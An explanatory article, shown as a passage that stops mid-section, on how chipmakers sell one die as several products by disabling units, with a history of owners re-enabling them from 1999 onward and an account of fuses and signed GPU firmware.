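# Can a chip sold as a lower-end version be turned into the higher-performance one by its buyer?

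## How one chip design is sold as several products

Intel, AMD and Nvidia each sell the same chip design under several names and at several prices, with some of the circuits switched off in the cheaper products. They do this with desktop processors, graphics cards, cryptocurrency mining cards and the accelerators that train AI models. Someone who buys the cheaper product may therefore own hardware that could run faster than it does, and since around 2000 some buyers have found ways to switch the disabled circuits back on. Other buyers can't do this because the circuits in their product are broken or physically absent.

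When two products share a design, the one with less performance or fewer features is the restricted version and the other is the full version. "Full" is relative, since even an expensive full version usually has some unused silicon.

### The parts of a graphics card

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. A factory prints many copies of a design onto a round silicon wafer, tests them and cuts them apart. Each good die goes into a package, a housing with electrical contacts, and the package goes onto a circuit board that supplies power and connects the chip to the rest of the computer. A company can use one die design in many products. In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, the security researcher Kate (2026) counts almost 20 that use Nvidia's GA100 die. The best known is the A100, a data-centre card for AI and scientific computing that NVIDIA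 (2020) introduced together with the die.

A graphics processor (GPU) consists largely of many copies of one block, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor (SM). The GA100 design has 128 SMs. Each contains 64 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) and four tensor cores, which multiply the small grids of numbers that AI models use in bulk. Because the SMs are identical, the chip still works, only more slowly, when some of them are off, so one GPU design is easy to sell at several speeds.

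The GA100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and sits beside the die in the same package. The first A100 had five active stacks, which together held 40 gigabytes and could deliver 1,555 gigabytes per second. Gaming cards generally use separate memory chips on the circuit board, which a skilled technician can reach far more easily than anything inside a package.

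A card exchanges data with its host computer through a standard slot called PCI Express (PCIe), which carries 31.5 gigabytes per second on the A100. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, carries 300 gigabytes per second in each direction on the A100, roughly ten times as much. A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which must then exchange data, so a card without NVLink can be a poor choice for that work even if its arithmetic speed has not been reduced.

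Finally, the device relies on two kinds of software, firmware and a driver. Firmware is the low-level program that runs on the device and configures it at start-up. On a graphics card, the start-up firmware is called the vBIOS. The driver is the program on the host computer that operates the card.

### Defects and spare units

One reason to switch parts off is that some of them do not work. Dust and process errors leave a scattering of defects on every wafer, and a large die is more likely to catch one. The share of dies that come out without a defect is the yield. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a paper on manufacturing costs, gives the usual formula as

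yield = (1 + DS/c)^(−c)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area, S is the area of the die, and c describes how strongly the defects cluster. If they fall independently of each other, c is very large and the formula turns into e^(−DS).

The GA100 measures 826 square millimetres, or 8.26 square centimetres, and comes from the 7-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) puts that process at 0.09 defects per square centimetre. Multiplying the two gives an average of 0.74 defects per die. With independent defects, 100 dies would then divide up roughly like this:

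| Defects on the die | Dies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| One | 35 |
| Two | 13 |
| Three or more | 4 |

Suppose each defect ruins only one pair of neighbouring SMs. If Nvidia sold only dies with all 128 SMs working, it could sell 48 of the 100. If it advertised 124 SMs instead, it would give up 3% of the speed but could sell 96 dies from the same wafer, twice as many.

Sorting finished dies by their test results and selling them as different products is called binning, and it is much older than AI chips. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) recounts that in 2006 Intel sold a two-core processor, the Core Duo, and when one core was faulty, Intel disabled it and sold the chip as a Core Solo. Cerebras makes a rival AI chip and uses this history to advertise its own approach, but its figures for Nvidia's later H100 are close to the GA100 example, with 72 dies on a wafer and about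 59 defects among them. The H100 die has 144 SMs, and the product has 132. Nvidia's current gaming flagship, the RTX 5090, follows the same pattern. Nvidia lists 192 SMs with four texture units each for the GB202 die, but 680 texture units for the RTX 5090 card, which works out to 170 SMs.

On real dies, defects cluster, and they also hit memory controllers and other circuits that have no spare copies nearby. Some chips have no defects but cannot reach the intended speed. Nvidia enabled only 108 of the A100's 128 SMs. At launch, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* took the gap as a sign of the yields on such a large die, and guessed that Nvidia was also saving good dies for later products. By the numbers above, random defects alone would not require 20 spare SMs, although a company setting a specification early in production has reason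 to be cautious. Kate's experience with cheaper cards also suggests that defects don't explain the whole gap, since she reports about 120 to 126 working SMs per die, depending on luck.

*Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026) describes a process the industry calls floorsweeping. The maker disables a chip's defective units and then, where necessary, working ones too, until every chip matches the same specification. Some of the SMs that are switched off therefore still work. The 12 disabled SMs can be in different places on two H100s with the same label, so a list of good units from one card may be wrong for the next. An owner who turned everything on would turn on the broken units as well.

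### Selling to two kinds of customer

Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card that went on sale in September 2021 at $4,299, uses the GA100 die with only 70 of its 128 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) switched on. Defects cannot explain why so many are off, because at fewer than one defect per die, hardly any GA100 would lose 58 SMs.

The other motive is market segmentation, offering different versions to customers who would pay different amounts. Economists call the cheaper version a damaged good when the maker produces it by disabling features. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) opens with a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs. On the cheaper model, Sharp hid the necessary button under the remote control's plastic cover, and enthusiasts got the feature back by cutting a hole in the cover.

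Selling one design as several products can increase the maker's revenue. In an invented example, a laboratory would pay $10,000 for a powerful card, and a cryptocurrency miner would pay $4,000 for any card that mines well. With a single product, the maker can sell one card for $10,000 or two for $4,000 each, so its revenue is at most $10,000. If it adds a second version that mines well but is nearly useless to the laboratory, it can bring in close to $14,000. This fails if the laboratory can buy the $4,000 card and turn it into the $10,000 one, so makers work to prevent that.

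McAfee works out when a damaged version is profitable even though it costs as much to make as the full one. The damage has to reduce the product's value proportionally more for high-paying customers than for low-paying ones. If every customer valued the restricted version at 60% of the full one, offering it would lose money. The mining card fits the profitable case rather well. Mining Ethereum, the currency it was built for, depends mainly on fast memory, and Nvidia left the memory speed alone. It instead slowed down the fused multiply-add (FMA), an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and that AI and scientific programs use constantly.

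Nvidia openly separated gamers from miners. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (February 2021), it announced that it would halve the Ethereum mining speed of a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, and launched the CMP line for miners. Its stated aim was to keep gaming cards available to gamers.

Intel had drawn criticism for a similar arrangement thirty years earlier. Tredennick (1991), writing in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, listed three Intel processors that used essentially the same die. The 486DX cost $588. The 486SX, with its unit for fractional arithmetic disabled, cost $258. Owners of the 486SX who later wanted that unit could buy a 487SX for $799. According to Tech Monitor, the 487SX was a complete 486 with its pins wired differently, and once installed it disabled the original chip entirely.

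In practice, binning and segmentation overlap. A maker may introduce a cheap product to sell flawed dies and then find that the product sells better than expected. TechSpot notes that when demand for a cheaper model is high, a buyer may get a very capable chip sold as the lesser part. The buyer cannot tell from the label alone which kind of die is inside. Since 2022, US export rules have added a legal boundary between markets, and Nvidia has responded with restricted versions of its chips for China.

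### Working out the speed of each version

The theoretical top speed of a GA100 product in FP32 arithmetic follows from four numbers:

peak speed = SMs × 64 units × 2 operations × clock rate

The factor of 2 is there because one FMA counts as two operations. The clock rate is the number of steps per second, which is 1.41 billion (1.41 GHz) for both the A100 and the mining card at full speed. For the A100, the product is 108 × 64 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or 19.5 trillion operations per second. This is usually written as 19.5 teraflops (TFLOPS), where one TFLOPS is one trillion operations on fractional numbers per second.

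| GA100 configuration | SMs on | Clock | Peak FP32 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB cards | 56 | 1.44 GHz | 10.3 TFLOPS |
| CMP 170HX | 70 | 1.41 GHz | 12.6 TFLOPS |
| A100 | 108 | 1.41 GHz | 19.5 TFLOPS |
| Whole die | 128 | 1.41 GHz | 23.1 TFLOPS |

The configurations come from TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GA100*. None of the cards it lists has all 128 SMs enabled, so the last row shows the chip's maximum rather than a product. The first row shows that Nvidia has also sold GA100 cards with fewer SMs than the mining card.

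The same method works for the tensor cores, which matter more for AI. Each SM's four tensor cores together perform 1,024 FMAs per clock step on 16-bit numbers. Using 1,024 instead of 64 in the calculation gives 312 TFLOPS for the A100, which matches Nvidia's official figure, and about 202 TFLOPS for a GA100 with 70 SMs.

The table's peak figure of 12.6 TFLOPS for the CMP 170HX mining card assumes that nothing else limits the chip. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi measured only 0.39 TFLOPS with fused multiply-add (FMA) instructions, which is slower than a desktop processor. That is almost exactly one thirty-second of the peak, which suggests a deliberate limit. With separate multiplications and additions, the card reached 6.3 TFLOPS. niconiconi took this for a second, milder restriction, because a diagnostic tool had reported 128 arithmetic units per SM and a peak of 25 TFLOPS. The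 correct count is 64, and since a separate multiplication or addition does one operation where an FMA does two, the peak without FMA should be half of 12.6, or 6.3 TFLOPS. Nvidia therefore appears not to have restricted ordinary additions and multiplications.

### Where a restriction can sit

A maker can impose a limit in six places, and what a buyer would have to change is different in each.

The simplest case is hardware that is absent or defective. Changing a setting can't repair a broken SM or add a memory stack that the factory left out. The buyer would have to replace the part, which usually means buying another chip if the part is inside the die or sealed in the package.

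A fuse is a bit on the die that the maker can set, or "blow", once and that normally stays set permanently. After testing, the maker uses fuses to record which units should stay off, and the chip reads them each time it starts. According to Kate, Nvidia uses them both to manage defects and to separate products. A buyer cannot restore a blown fuse at a reasonable cost, so they would need to override the setting after the chip has read it or interfere with the reading itself.

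Makers can also set limits in firmware, which a buyer could in principle remove by installing a different version, perhaps the one from the more expensive product. Makers guard against this by signing the firmware, so that the chip runs only versions carrying their cryptographic signature. Nobody outside the company can produce that signature, so the buyer would need to find a flaw in the checking process. For this reason, niconiconi thought a modified vBIOS was unlikely to remove the CMP 170HX's limits.

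A driver restriction is the easiest for a buyer to reach, because the driver runs on the buyer's own computer. Nvidia said the RTX 3060's driver checked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. To avoid this limit, the buyer would need an altered driver, or a version without the check, that still works with the card.

The circuit board may lack parts that the chip could use. niconiconi found that Nvidia had left small components off the CMP 170HX's PCIe connection, so only four of its 16 lanes worked. A buyer can add missing components, but the gain may be small if something else also limits performance. On this card, the chip or its firmware also limited every lane to the oldest and slowest PCIe standard. Adding the components would raise the connection's speed from about 1 to 4 gigabytes per second, compared with 31.5 on the A100.

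The sixth possibility is a licence, where the maker charges to turn on a feature already in the silicon. In 2010, Intel sold a $50 activation code that gave a cheap Pentium processor more cache memory and a second set of processing threads. It later built a more elaborate system for server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Preps Software Defined Xeon CPUs* reproduces Intel's description, in which the customer loads a token, the processor authenticates it against a stored key, and the feature turns on. Customers could pay once or by usage. The public code repository was archived in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* concluded that Intel had abandoned the project. Under a licence, the buyer can legitimately unlock the feature by paying. A buyer who doesn't pay faces the same obstacle as with signed firmware.

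### What a successful unlock requires

To unlock a product is to re-enable hardware that is already present in it and working. Four things have to be true:

1. The hardware is there and works.
2. The owner can change the setting that keeps it off.
3. The circuit board supports it, with enough power, cooling and connections.
4. The software accepts the result, so that the firmware starts the chip and the driver runs it.

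The CMP 170HX shows that a card can meet some of the four conditions and not others. Besides its idle SMs, it has unused memory. According to Kate, the version sold with 8 gigabytes carries about 80, and the version sold with 10 carries about 40. niconiconi found the board almost identical to that of a 40-gigabyte A100, apart from the omitted components, and repaired a broken card using leaked A100 schematics. For several years the obstacle was the second condition, because nobody had published a way past the fuses and the signed firmware. A card can also meet the conditions for one feature and fail them for another. In July 2026 a user posted measurements of unlocked cards in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. FP32 speed was back at 12.6 TFLOPS, the speed the formula gives for 70 SMs, but arithmetic on 8-bit integers was still far slower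 than on an A100.

If the hardware is missing, the buyer has to rebuild the product by adding or replacing parts such as memory chips or the board itself. A rebuild can go beyond anything the maker sold, but it takes equipment and skill, and the new parts still have to satisfy the last two conditions. Some projects combine a rebuild with an unlock. For example, an owner may do a small rebuild by adding the missing PCIe components to a mining card, and also lift the card's arithmetic limit.

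A workaround leaves the restriction in place and uses software to avoid it. The clearest case is the throttled FMA on the CMP 170HX. The card performs separate multiplications and additions at normal speed, so a programmer can rewrite or recompile a program to use those instead of FMAs. Xing (2025) tested this in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* and measured more than 15 times the original FP32 speed. The theoretical limit is 16 times. A true unlock would give twice that, because an FMA does two operations in one instruction.

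How much that matters depends on the program. niconiconi changed two lines of code to remove the FMAs from FluidX3D, a fluid simulation that spends most of its time waiting for memory, and its speed more than tripled, to 90% of an A100's. Other software is harder to change because many scientific libraries contain hand-tuned routines built around FMA. Splitting the instruction in two also adds a rounding step, which can spoil a calculation that depends on the extra precision.

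## 1999 to 2016: disabled parts that buyers could switch back on

Between 1999 and 2016, owners of cheaper processors and graphics cards repeatedly found products whose disabled parts they could turn on at home. Most of these products came from AMD and from ATI, the graphics company that AMD bought in 2006. Nearly every attempt succeeded on some models, while about half did on others.

### Athlon and Duron: cuts on top of the package

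A processor's clock rate is the clock rate of its connection to the motherboard times a number called the multiplier. With a 100 MHz connection, a multiplier of 8 gives 800 MHz and 9 gives 900 MHz. An owner who can change the multiplier can run a cheap chip at the speed of an expensive one, provided the chip still works at that speed.

In 2000, AMD set the multiplier and voltage of its Athlon and Duron processors through tiny metal bridges on top of the package. Tom's Hardware's *Modifying An Asus A7V Motherboard For Duron-Overclocking* explains that AMD cut some of them with a laser, in a pattern that depended on the model, whereas Intel kept its multiplier lock inside the chip. OS/2 Museum's *Learn Something Old Every Day, Part XIX* infers that the bridges let AMD package and test a chip before deciding which product it would become. The bridges also determined whether a chip identified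 itself as a Duron, an Athlon or an Athlon MP, the version for machines with two processors.

On the earliest chips, AMD left a group of bridges called L1 intact, and owners with a suitable motherboard could choose another multiplier. In July 2000, *AMD Thunderbird & Duron Overclocking Revealed* (Shimpi, 2000) relayed readers' reports that newer chips arrived with every L1 bridge cut. Shimpi expected that conductive ink would rejoin them. In September, *Thunderbirds are GO!* (Ross, 2000) reported that a processor had been running for a month with the cuts drawn over in ordinary pencil, which worked because graphite conducts electricity. The repair restored only the choice of multiplier, and how much faster the processor could run depended on the individual chip.

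AMD made the repair harder over the next two years. When the Athlon XP came out in October 2001, Lew (2001) found that the laser had burned deep pits where the bridges used to be. A week later, he bought a chip with longer cuts. In March 2002, Sun (2002) reported in *The AXP21K+ Trick* that the usual L1 repair no longer worked on the Athlon XP 2100+.

On a later Duron, AMD used a bridge to switch off 192 of the chip's 256 kilobytes of cache, the fast memory on the die. Enthusiasts who rejoined the bridge got the missing cache back on only some chips. Unlike running a chip faster than its label, this meant turning on circuits that AMD had disabled, some of which did not work.

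### Radeon 9500: four pipelines or eight

ATI's Radeon 9700, a graphics card from 2002, had eight pixel pipelines, units that work in parallel to compute the colours of points on the screen. The Radeon 9500 used the same chip with four pipelines turned off. *ATI 9500NP / 9800SE Hardmod* (W1zzard, 2004) shows that the position of one small resistor controlled this setting. Owners could also turn the pipelines on without moving the resistor. The driver identified the model by an ID number, and Neowin's *Turn your Radeon 9500 into 9700 using software* reported that a developer got all eight pipelines running by changing the driver.

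The result also depended on the circuit board. ATI built some 9500s on the 9700's board, which had a 256-bit connection to the memory, and others on a board with only a 128-bit connection. The *Radeon 9500 mod thread*, a guide on the AnandTech forum, notes that software cannot add the copper traces missing from the second board. A 9500 on the 256-bit board could become a 9700, while one on the 128-bit board could only become a 9500 Pro, a model between the two.

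An owner called Creig posted measurements in *Poll*, a survey thread started by jaybee. With all eight pipelines on, the card's rate of filling the screen with textures almost doubled, from 1,104 to 2,163 million per second. The score in 3DMark2001, a test that imitates games, rose by only 14%. With a faster processor the gain was 20%, which suggests the rest of the computer had been limiting the card.

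A faulty pipeline produced checkerboards and stray dots on the screen, which owners called artefacts. According to the *ATI Softmod FAQ* (2008), the chip could run only with four or eight pipelines, so one faulty pipeline was enough to make the unlock fail. The forum guide says some cards had no faulty pipelines because ATI started with rejected 9700 chips whose faults lay among the four disabled pipelines, then ran short of them and filled the remaining orders with perfect chips.

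The guide's author guessed that about 60% of attempts succeeded. Another owner, in *Radeon 9500 and softmodding*, estimated 25% to 50%. Jaybee's poll had six clean cards out of 16 at one point and ten out of 20 later. A sample of 20 is too small to show which estimate is right, because ten successes would be unsurprising at any true rate between roughly 30% and 70%. Some of the successes were also doubtful. One participant's card seemed perfect until he turned on the heaviest image smoothing in one game, and he suspected that many others had not tested their cards hard enough to see the errors.

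### GeForce 6800: a lock in two layers

Nvidia's GeForce 6800 of 2004 had 12 pixel pipelines and five vertex units, which calculate the positions of the corners of 3D shapes. The full die had 16 pipelines and six vertex units. Owners used a tuning program called RivaTuner to turn on disabled units. According to its developer's explanation, reproduced by AlterEgo in *RivaTuner 2.0 RC 15.1*, Nvidia restricted the chip in two ways. The chip has a register with one bit for each vertex unit and each group of four pipelines, and a 1 turns that unit or group on. After testing, Nvidia wired the bits of bad units permanently to 0. If a chip still had more working units than a GeForce 6800 should have, the card's vBIOS turned off the surplus at start-up.

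The first version of the program could only re-enable units that the vBIOS had disabled, and TweakPC's *RivaTuner 2.0 Release Candidate 15.1* put the success rate at fewer than one card in ten. The developer had written that the chip would ignore any attempt to enable a unit wired to 0, but in the next version he found a way to enable those units too. The changelog, posted by Matula, warned that they had not passed Nvidia's tests and that using them might damage the card.

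Before releasing that version, the developer had volunteers try it on 20 cards. humppa, in *Neuer Rivatuner RC15.2*, relayed the results:

| Outcome | Cards out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Everything worked | 5 |
| All vertex units worked, but not all pipelines | 12 |
| All pipelines worked, but not all vertex units | 1 |
| No improvement | 2 |

Ninety per cent of the 20 cards improved in some way, and the thread's title emphasised how few had failed. But most of the cards gained only vertex units, which another participant dismissed as bringing little speed. Only six got all their pixel pipelines. In *How to unlock Pipelines and Vertex Shader on a 6800 (nu/le/gs)*, an owner recalled a larger poll in which about half of some 300 attempts had produced working pipelines without artefacts. That is a higher rate than six in 20, but a test of 20 cards is too small to contradict it.

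The gains also varied. humppa's card went from 2,567 to 3,655 points in 3DMark05, an increase of 42%. Something else had probably changed between the two runs, because the card had gained only a third more pipelines and a fifth more vertex units at the same clock rate. An owner in the other thread got 7% from the extra pipelines alone.

### Phenom II: hidden processor cores

AMD made its two-core Phenom II X2 and three-core Phenom II X3 processors from a four-core die. In February 2009, TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 Can be Unlocked to Phenom II X4?* relayed a discovery from Korea that Advanced Clock Calibration, a motherboard setting meant to help with overclocking, could turn the X3's fourth core back on. For its article *Phenom II*, Tom's Hardware asked two motherboard makers how this worked, but neither could give details. AMD had previously said that the setting did nothing on these processors.

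Shimpi (2010), in *Unlocking the Phenom II X2 555*, turned a $99 dual-core chip into the equivalent of a $160 quad-core. The speed of the slower stage of a video-encoding test nearly doubled, from 10.9 to 21.1 frames per second. Without additional voltage, the chip's maximum clock speed fell from 3.8 GHz on two cores to 3.6 GHz on four.

ASRock, one of the two motherboard makers, tested a number of processors and gave Tom's Hardware the results. Roughly a third unlocked and ran stably, a third unlocked but were unstable, and a third did not unlock. The rate of stable unlocks is lower than most owners' estimates. One contributor to *Dual-Core Phenom, successful core unlocking?* (2009), who had read many reports, estimated 70% to 90% for dual-cores and 50% to 60% for triple-cores. Another owner, in *Want to get a Phenom II X2 555*, guessed about 50% for the dual-core. ASRock had an interest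 in the feature but no obvious reason to understate how well it worked, and it presumably counted its failures, which owners on a forum may not mention.

The estimates suggest that dual-cores unlocked completely more often than triple-cores. If defects were the only reason for disabling cores, the opposite should be true, since both of a dual-core's missing cores would have to work. Shimpi's account of AMD's position offers an explanation. As production improved, AMD had too few faulty quad-core dies to meet the demand for dual-cores. Designing a separate dual-core die would have been expensive, so AMD disabled two good cores and accepted the lower price. Later dual-cores were therefore more likely to unlock than early ones.

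### Radeon HD 6950: the largest survey

In December 2010, AMD launched the Radeon HD 6970, with 1,536 arithmetic units, and the HD 6950, which used the same die with only 1,408 units enabled. W1zzard (2010) explains in *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod* that AMD could disable units with fuses, which he knew no way to reverse, or through the vBIOS. AMD normally used the vBIOS method for samples and fuses for the cards it sold. The first HD 6950s in the shops had only the vBIOS lock, so buyers could enable the remaining units by installing the HD 6970's vBIOS.

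At the HD 6970's clock rates, the converted card performed just as well as the real one, but most of the gain came from the clock rates. Legit Reviews' *Unlocking The AMD Radeon HD 6950 to 6970* tested the changes separately and found that the additional units alone made little difference, and in some tests almost none, which is plausible since there were only 9% more of them. The conversion also left the HD 6950's power limit in place. When W1zzard raised the limit, the card drew 252 watts, more than the 225 its specification allowed. He considered the excess harmless.

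W1zzard collected owners' results by brand until late March. Of the 696 cards reported, 672 (97%) unlocked and worked, 23 unlocked but showed rendering errors, and one did not unlock. The brands had similar results, which isn't surprising because all the early cards came from the same production.

The figure is probably too high, because the owners chose whether to report. If owners whose cards failed were only a third as likely to post as those whose cards worked, there would have been 72 failures rather than the 24 reported, and the true rate would be 90%. If they were a tenth as likely to post, it would be 74%. Most HD 6950s would therefore have worked even if the bias was strong. The same correction lowers a middling result much more. In the Radeon 9500 poll, ten of the 20 cards were clean, but if failures were reported a third as often as successes, the true rate would be 25%.

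Timing also distorts the survey, which covers only the cards on sale in the first three months. Owners of some later versions mostly reported failure.

### R9 290: whole batches of good chips

The Radeon R9 290 of 2013 had 2,560 arithmetic units and the R9 290X had 2,816. According to PC Perspective's *So Apparently Some R9 290 Cards Can Flash in to a 290X* (2013), AMD should have cut off the extra 256 units with a laser, but certain batches contained fully working chips with only a software lock. Before changing anything, owners could check their cards with a small program, described in TechPowerUp's *Hawaiinfo core config information reader*, that distinguished units locked in hardware from units locked in software.

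Unlockable cards came in groups. One seller found that if one card in a box of five unlocked, the other four did too. That pattern would come from a decision about supply rather than from random defects. Softpedia's *VTX3D Radeon R9 290 Unlocked to R9 290X* reported, second-hand, that the company behind the VTX3D brand had not received enough cut-down chips in time and had used full ones with the R9 290's vBIOS.

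The retailer Overclockers UK bought a batch of these VTX3D cards, converted them and sold them with a two-year warranty. They cost about $400, the price of an ordinary R9 290, when an R9 290X cost $549. At equal clock rates, the additional units made games run a few per cent faster. The supply of convertible cards didn't last. Within weeks, Mujtaba's *New Radeon R9 290 Cards Can Not be Unlocked To R9 290X* passed on reports that new stock would not convert.

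### Fury: why some cards unlocked only halfway

AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X of 2015 has 64 compute units, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), while the cheaper R9 Fury has 56. A forum member called tx12 wrote a program that showed which eight units were off in an R9 Fury and could sometimes turn them on. *Some AMD GCN GPU Disabled Stream Processors Unlockable via Software* reported that success depended on luck, probably because AMD disabled some units with a laser and others through firmware.

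Take an invented die with three faulty compute units. AMD can't sell it as a Fury X. To sell it as a Fury, AMD has to switch off the three bad units and also five good ones, so that the card has the same 56 as every other Fury. What the owner can recover then depends on how AMD did it:

- If AMD cut off all eight with a laser, the owner gains nothing.
- If AMD cut off the three bad units and left the other five to the firmware, the owner can get five back and have 61.
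- If the firmware controls all eight, the owner can turn on the bad units too, and will see artefacts until they are off again.

AMD sold some fault-free dies as Furys because it needed more of that model. Such a die could become a complete Fury X if its disabled parts were turned off only in firmware.

A commenter on btarunr's report wrote that some owners had switched on four of the eight disabled units, but that a full unlock without artefacts was very hard to find. He suspected that AMD had so few of these chips that it sold every flawless one as a Fury X. Four more units raise the theoretical peak by 7%, and all eight would raise it by 14%. A Fury owner could switch on the good units and leave the bad ones off, whereas a Radeon 9500 with a single bad pipeline had to keep half its pipelines off.

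### RX 460 and RX 480: the cards of 2016

AMD sold the Radeon RX 460 with 896 of the die's 1,024 arithmetic units enabled, and owners of some models turned on the remaining 128 with a modified vBIOS.

AMD sold the Radeon RX 480 with 4 or 8 gigabytes of memory. Some of the first 4-gigabyte cards actually had 8 gigabytes on the board, but the vBIOS, the card's firmware, used only half of it. Buyers could make all of it available by installing the vBIOS from the 8-gigabyte version. This mainly helped with games whose data did not fit into 4 gigabytes. It did not work on cards built with only 4 gigabytes of memory chips.

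### Upgrades that Intel sold

In September 2010, Intel began selling a $50 activation code for the Pentium G6951, a $99 processor. According to *Intel release CPU upgrade cards* (Goodhead, 2010), the code raised the cache from 3 to 4 megabytes and turned on Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two streams of instructions. The buyer typed the code into a program. According to TechPowerUp, Intel's activation server checked the code before anything changed.

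Unlike a hobbyist unlock, Intel's upgrade was certain to work. Intel could only promise the fourth megabyte if it knew that it worked, so it had to reserve good dies for this processor. Intel's officials told eWeek that they wanted to let people upgrade easily without hiring a professional. The price was hard to defend, however. WikiChip's *Intel Upgrade Service* cites the objection that a buyer could have had a better processor, a Core i3, for about $15 extra in the first place. According to the article, the scheme makes more sense for laptops and other complete systems, whose owners can't easily replace the processor a few years later.

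In 2011, Intel extended the offer to three newer processors, one of them for laptops, again for $50. Engadget's *Binning* mocked the idea of paying for something "your CPU already does". Intel ended the service that year.

Intel returned to the idea in 2023 with the fourth generation of its Xeon server processors, selling its token system under the name Intel On Demand. Customers paid to enable accelerators (specialised circuits for jobs such as encryption, compression and copying data) and a larger protected area of memory. The token did not add cores. Intel appears to have abandoned this scheme as well.

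### What made the free unlocks possible, and what makers changed

The free unlocks all relied on a setting that the owner could change, whether a metal bridge, a driver, a motherboard option or the vBIOS. Graphics cards of this period could often run the vBIOS of a more expensive model. The owner also needed a die whose disabled parts still worked, and makers sold such dies whenever they ran out of faulty chips for the cheaper version.

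Chipmakers did not always object to unlocking. AMD told Tom's Hardware that the excitement was good for Phenom II X3 sales and that it had no plans to interfere. However, one motherboard maker said AMD was pressing it to change its firmware. ATI went further with the Radeon X800 GTO², which had 12 of its 16 pipelines enabled and only a vBIOS lock on the other four. TechPowerUp's *X800 GTO and GTO² to X850 XT Mod* (2005) reported no known cases of cards with a defective pipeline. By January 2006, many cards came with all 16 pipelines enabled, which Sapphire, the card's manufacturer, attributed to ATI relaxing its rules.

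When makers did want to stop buyers from unlocking parts, removing the setting that allowed it was not always enough. AMD left clock calibration out of its next motherboard chipset, but Asus soon found another way to offer core unlocking, which Tom's Hardware's *Meet Zosma* describes on a processor with four of its six cores active. Making a smaller die without the extra parts was more reliable. Participants in AlterEgo's thread expected Nvidia to move the GeForce 6800 to a new chip with only 12 pipelines, which would also be cheaper to make. TechSpot's *How to unlock your GeForce 6800* noted that the versions for the newer PCI Express slot could not be modified.

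The other remedy was to move the setting into the silicon. AMD's laser cuts on the Athlon were on top of the package, where buyers could bridge them with a pencil. On later graphics chips, AMD cut connections or blew fuses where owners could not reach them, and buyers of the later R9 290s found nothing to switch on. But a setting inside the chip is only safe if no software can override it, and RivaTuner's developer needed only one new version to override the one on the GeForce 6800.

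## 2010 to 2022: fuses, signed firmware and the limits that still fell

After 2010, Nvidia and AMD gradually blocked the methods owners had used to re-enable disabled parts of their chips. They recorded each product's limits in fuses inside the die and built chips that run only firmware signed by the maker. Copying an expensive card's vBIOS onto a cheaper one then no longer added cores, but it could still raise the card's power and clock limits, sometimes by a useful amount. Owners also continued to bypass restrictions in Nvidia's driver.

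### From the fuses to a running card

A new fuse normally holds a 0, which the factory can permanently change to a 1. Several fuses together can store a number, such as a mask with one bit for each unit that may have to stay off. envytools' *PFUSE*, written by programmers who reverse-engineered Nvidia's GPUs, lists two such masks on chips from the late 2000s, one for groups of SMs and one for sections of the memory system.

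In an invented example, a maker sells a chip with six of its eight groups of SMs turned on. The factory tests the chip and finds that group 3 is faulty. It blows the fuses for group 3 and for group 6, which works, so the mask reads 00100100. An owner who could read the mask would not be able to tell from it which of the two groups works.

Fuses also hold settings unrelated to product tiers. Nvidia, for example, uses some to store corrections for the chip's temperature sensor. An owner who somehow made a chip ignore all its fuses would lose those corrections too.

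At power-on, the chip copies the fuse values into registers, small storage cells that its other circuits can read quickly. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a hobbyist reference on the Nintendo Switch, describes such a step on Tegra, the Nvidia chip in that console. According to envytools, software cannot override the values that come from the fuses. If it could, someone could get around the fuses by changing the copy.

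Recent Nvidia cards also use signed firmware, which runs on a small processor called Falcon ("fast logic controller"). As hexkyz and SciresM recount in *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (2021), Nvidia first used Falcon to control a video decoder, then put copies throughout the GPU for jobs such as power management. Some copies have a "heavy secure" mode. Code in this mode can access almost everything on the chip, and the host computer cannot inspect the processor while the code runs.

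Only code signed by Nvidia can enter heavy secure mode. A boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the chip, checks the signature. Owners can't replace the ROM, and hexkyz and SciresM knew of no way even to read the one in the Switch's chip.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* and its companion pages *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* and *VBIOS* describe how cards of the Ampere generation start. This generation includes the A100 and the gaming cards of the RTX 30 series. With the fuses included, and much simplified, the order is:

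1. The chip copies its fuse values into registers.
2. A boot ROM reads the vBIOS from a memory chip on the circuit board and starts several of the small processors.
3. FWSEC, a signed program that comes with the vBIOS, runs on a Falcon in heavy secure mode. It checks the firmware for other processors and loads it.
4. The driver starts on the host computer. It can supply more firmware, but signed code on a Falcon checks that firmware before it runs.

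Each stage checks the one after it, and the software the owner controls comes last. The card has already started its most trusted code by the time the driver loads. An owner can write a different driver that sends the chip different requests, but it won't have permission to change the protected settings.

A signature is a number that Nvidia calculates from the firmware and a secret key. Changing even one bit of the firmware makes the signature invalid. On the GA102, the die used in the RTX 3080 and RTX 3090, each signature is 384 bytes (3,072 bits) long. It uses RSA, which has one key for signing and another for checking. The chip needs only the checking key, so someone who took it apart and read that key still could not sign new firmware.

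The Falcon in the Switch uses an older scheme with 16-byte signatures. It relies on AES, a cipher that uses the same key to create and check a signature, so every console has to contain that key. Anyone who extracted it could in principle sign firmware as Nvidia does.

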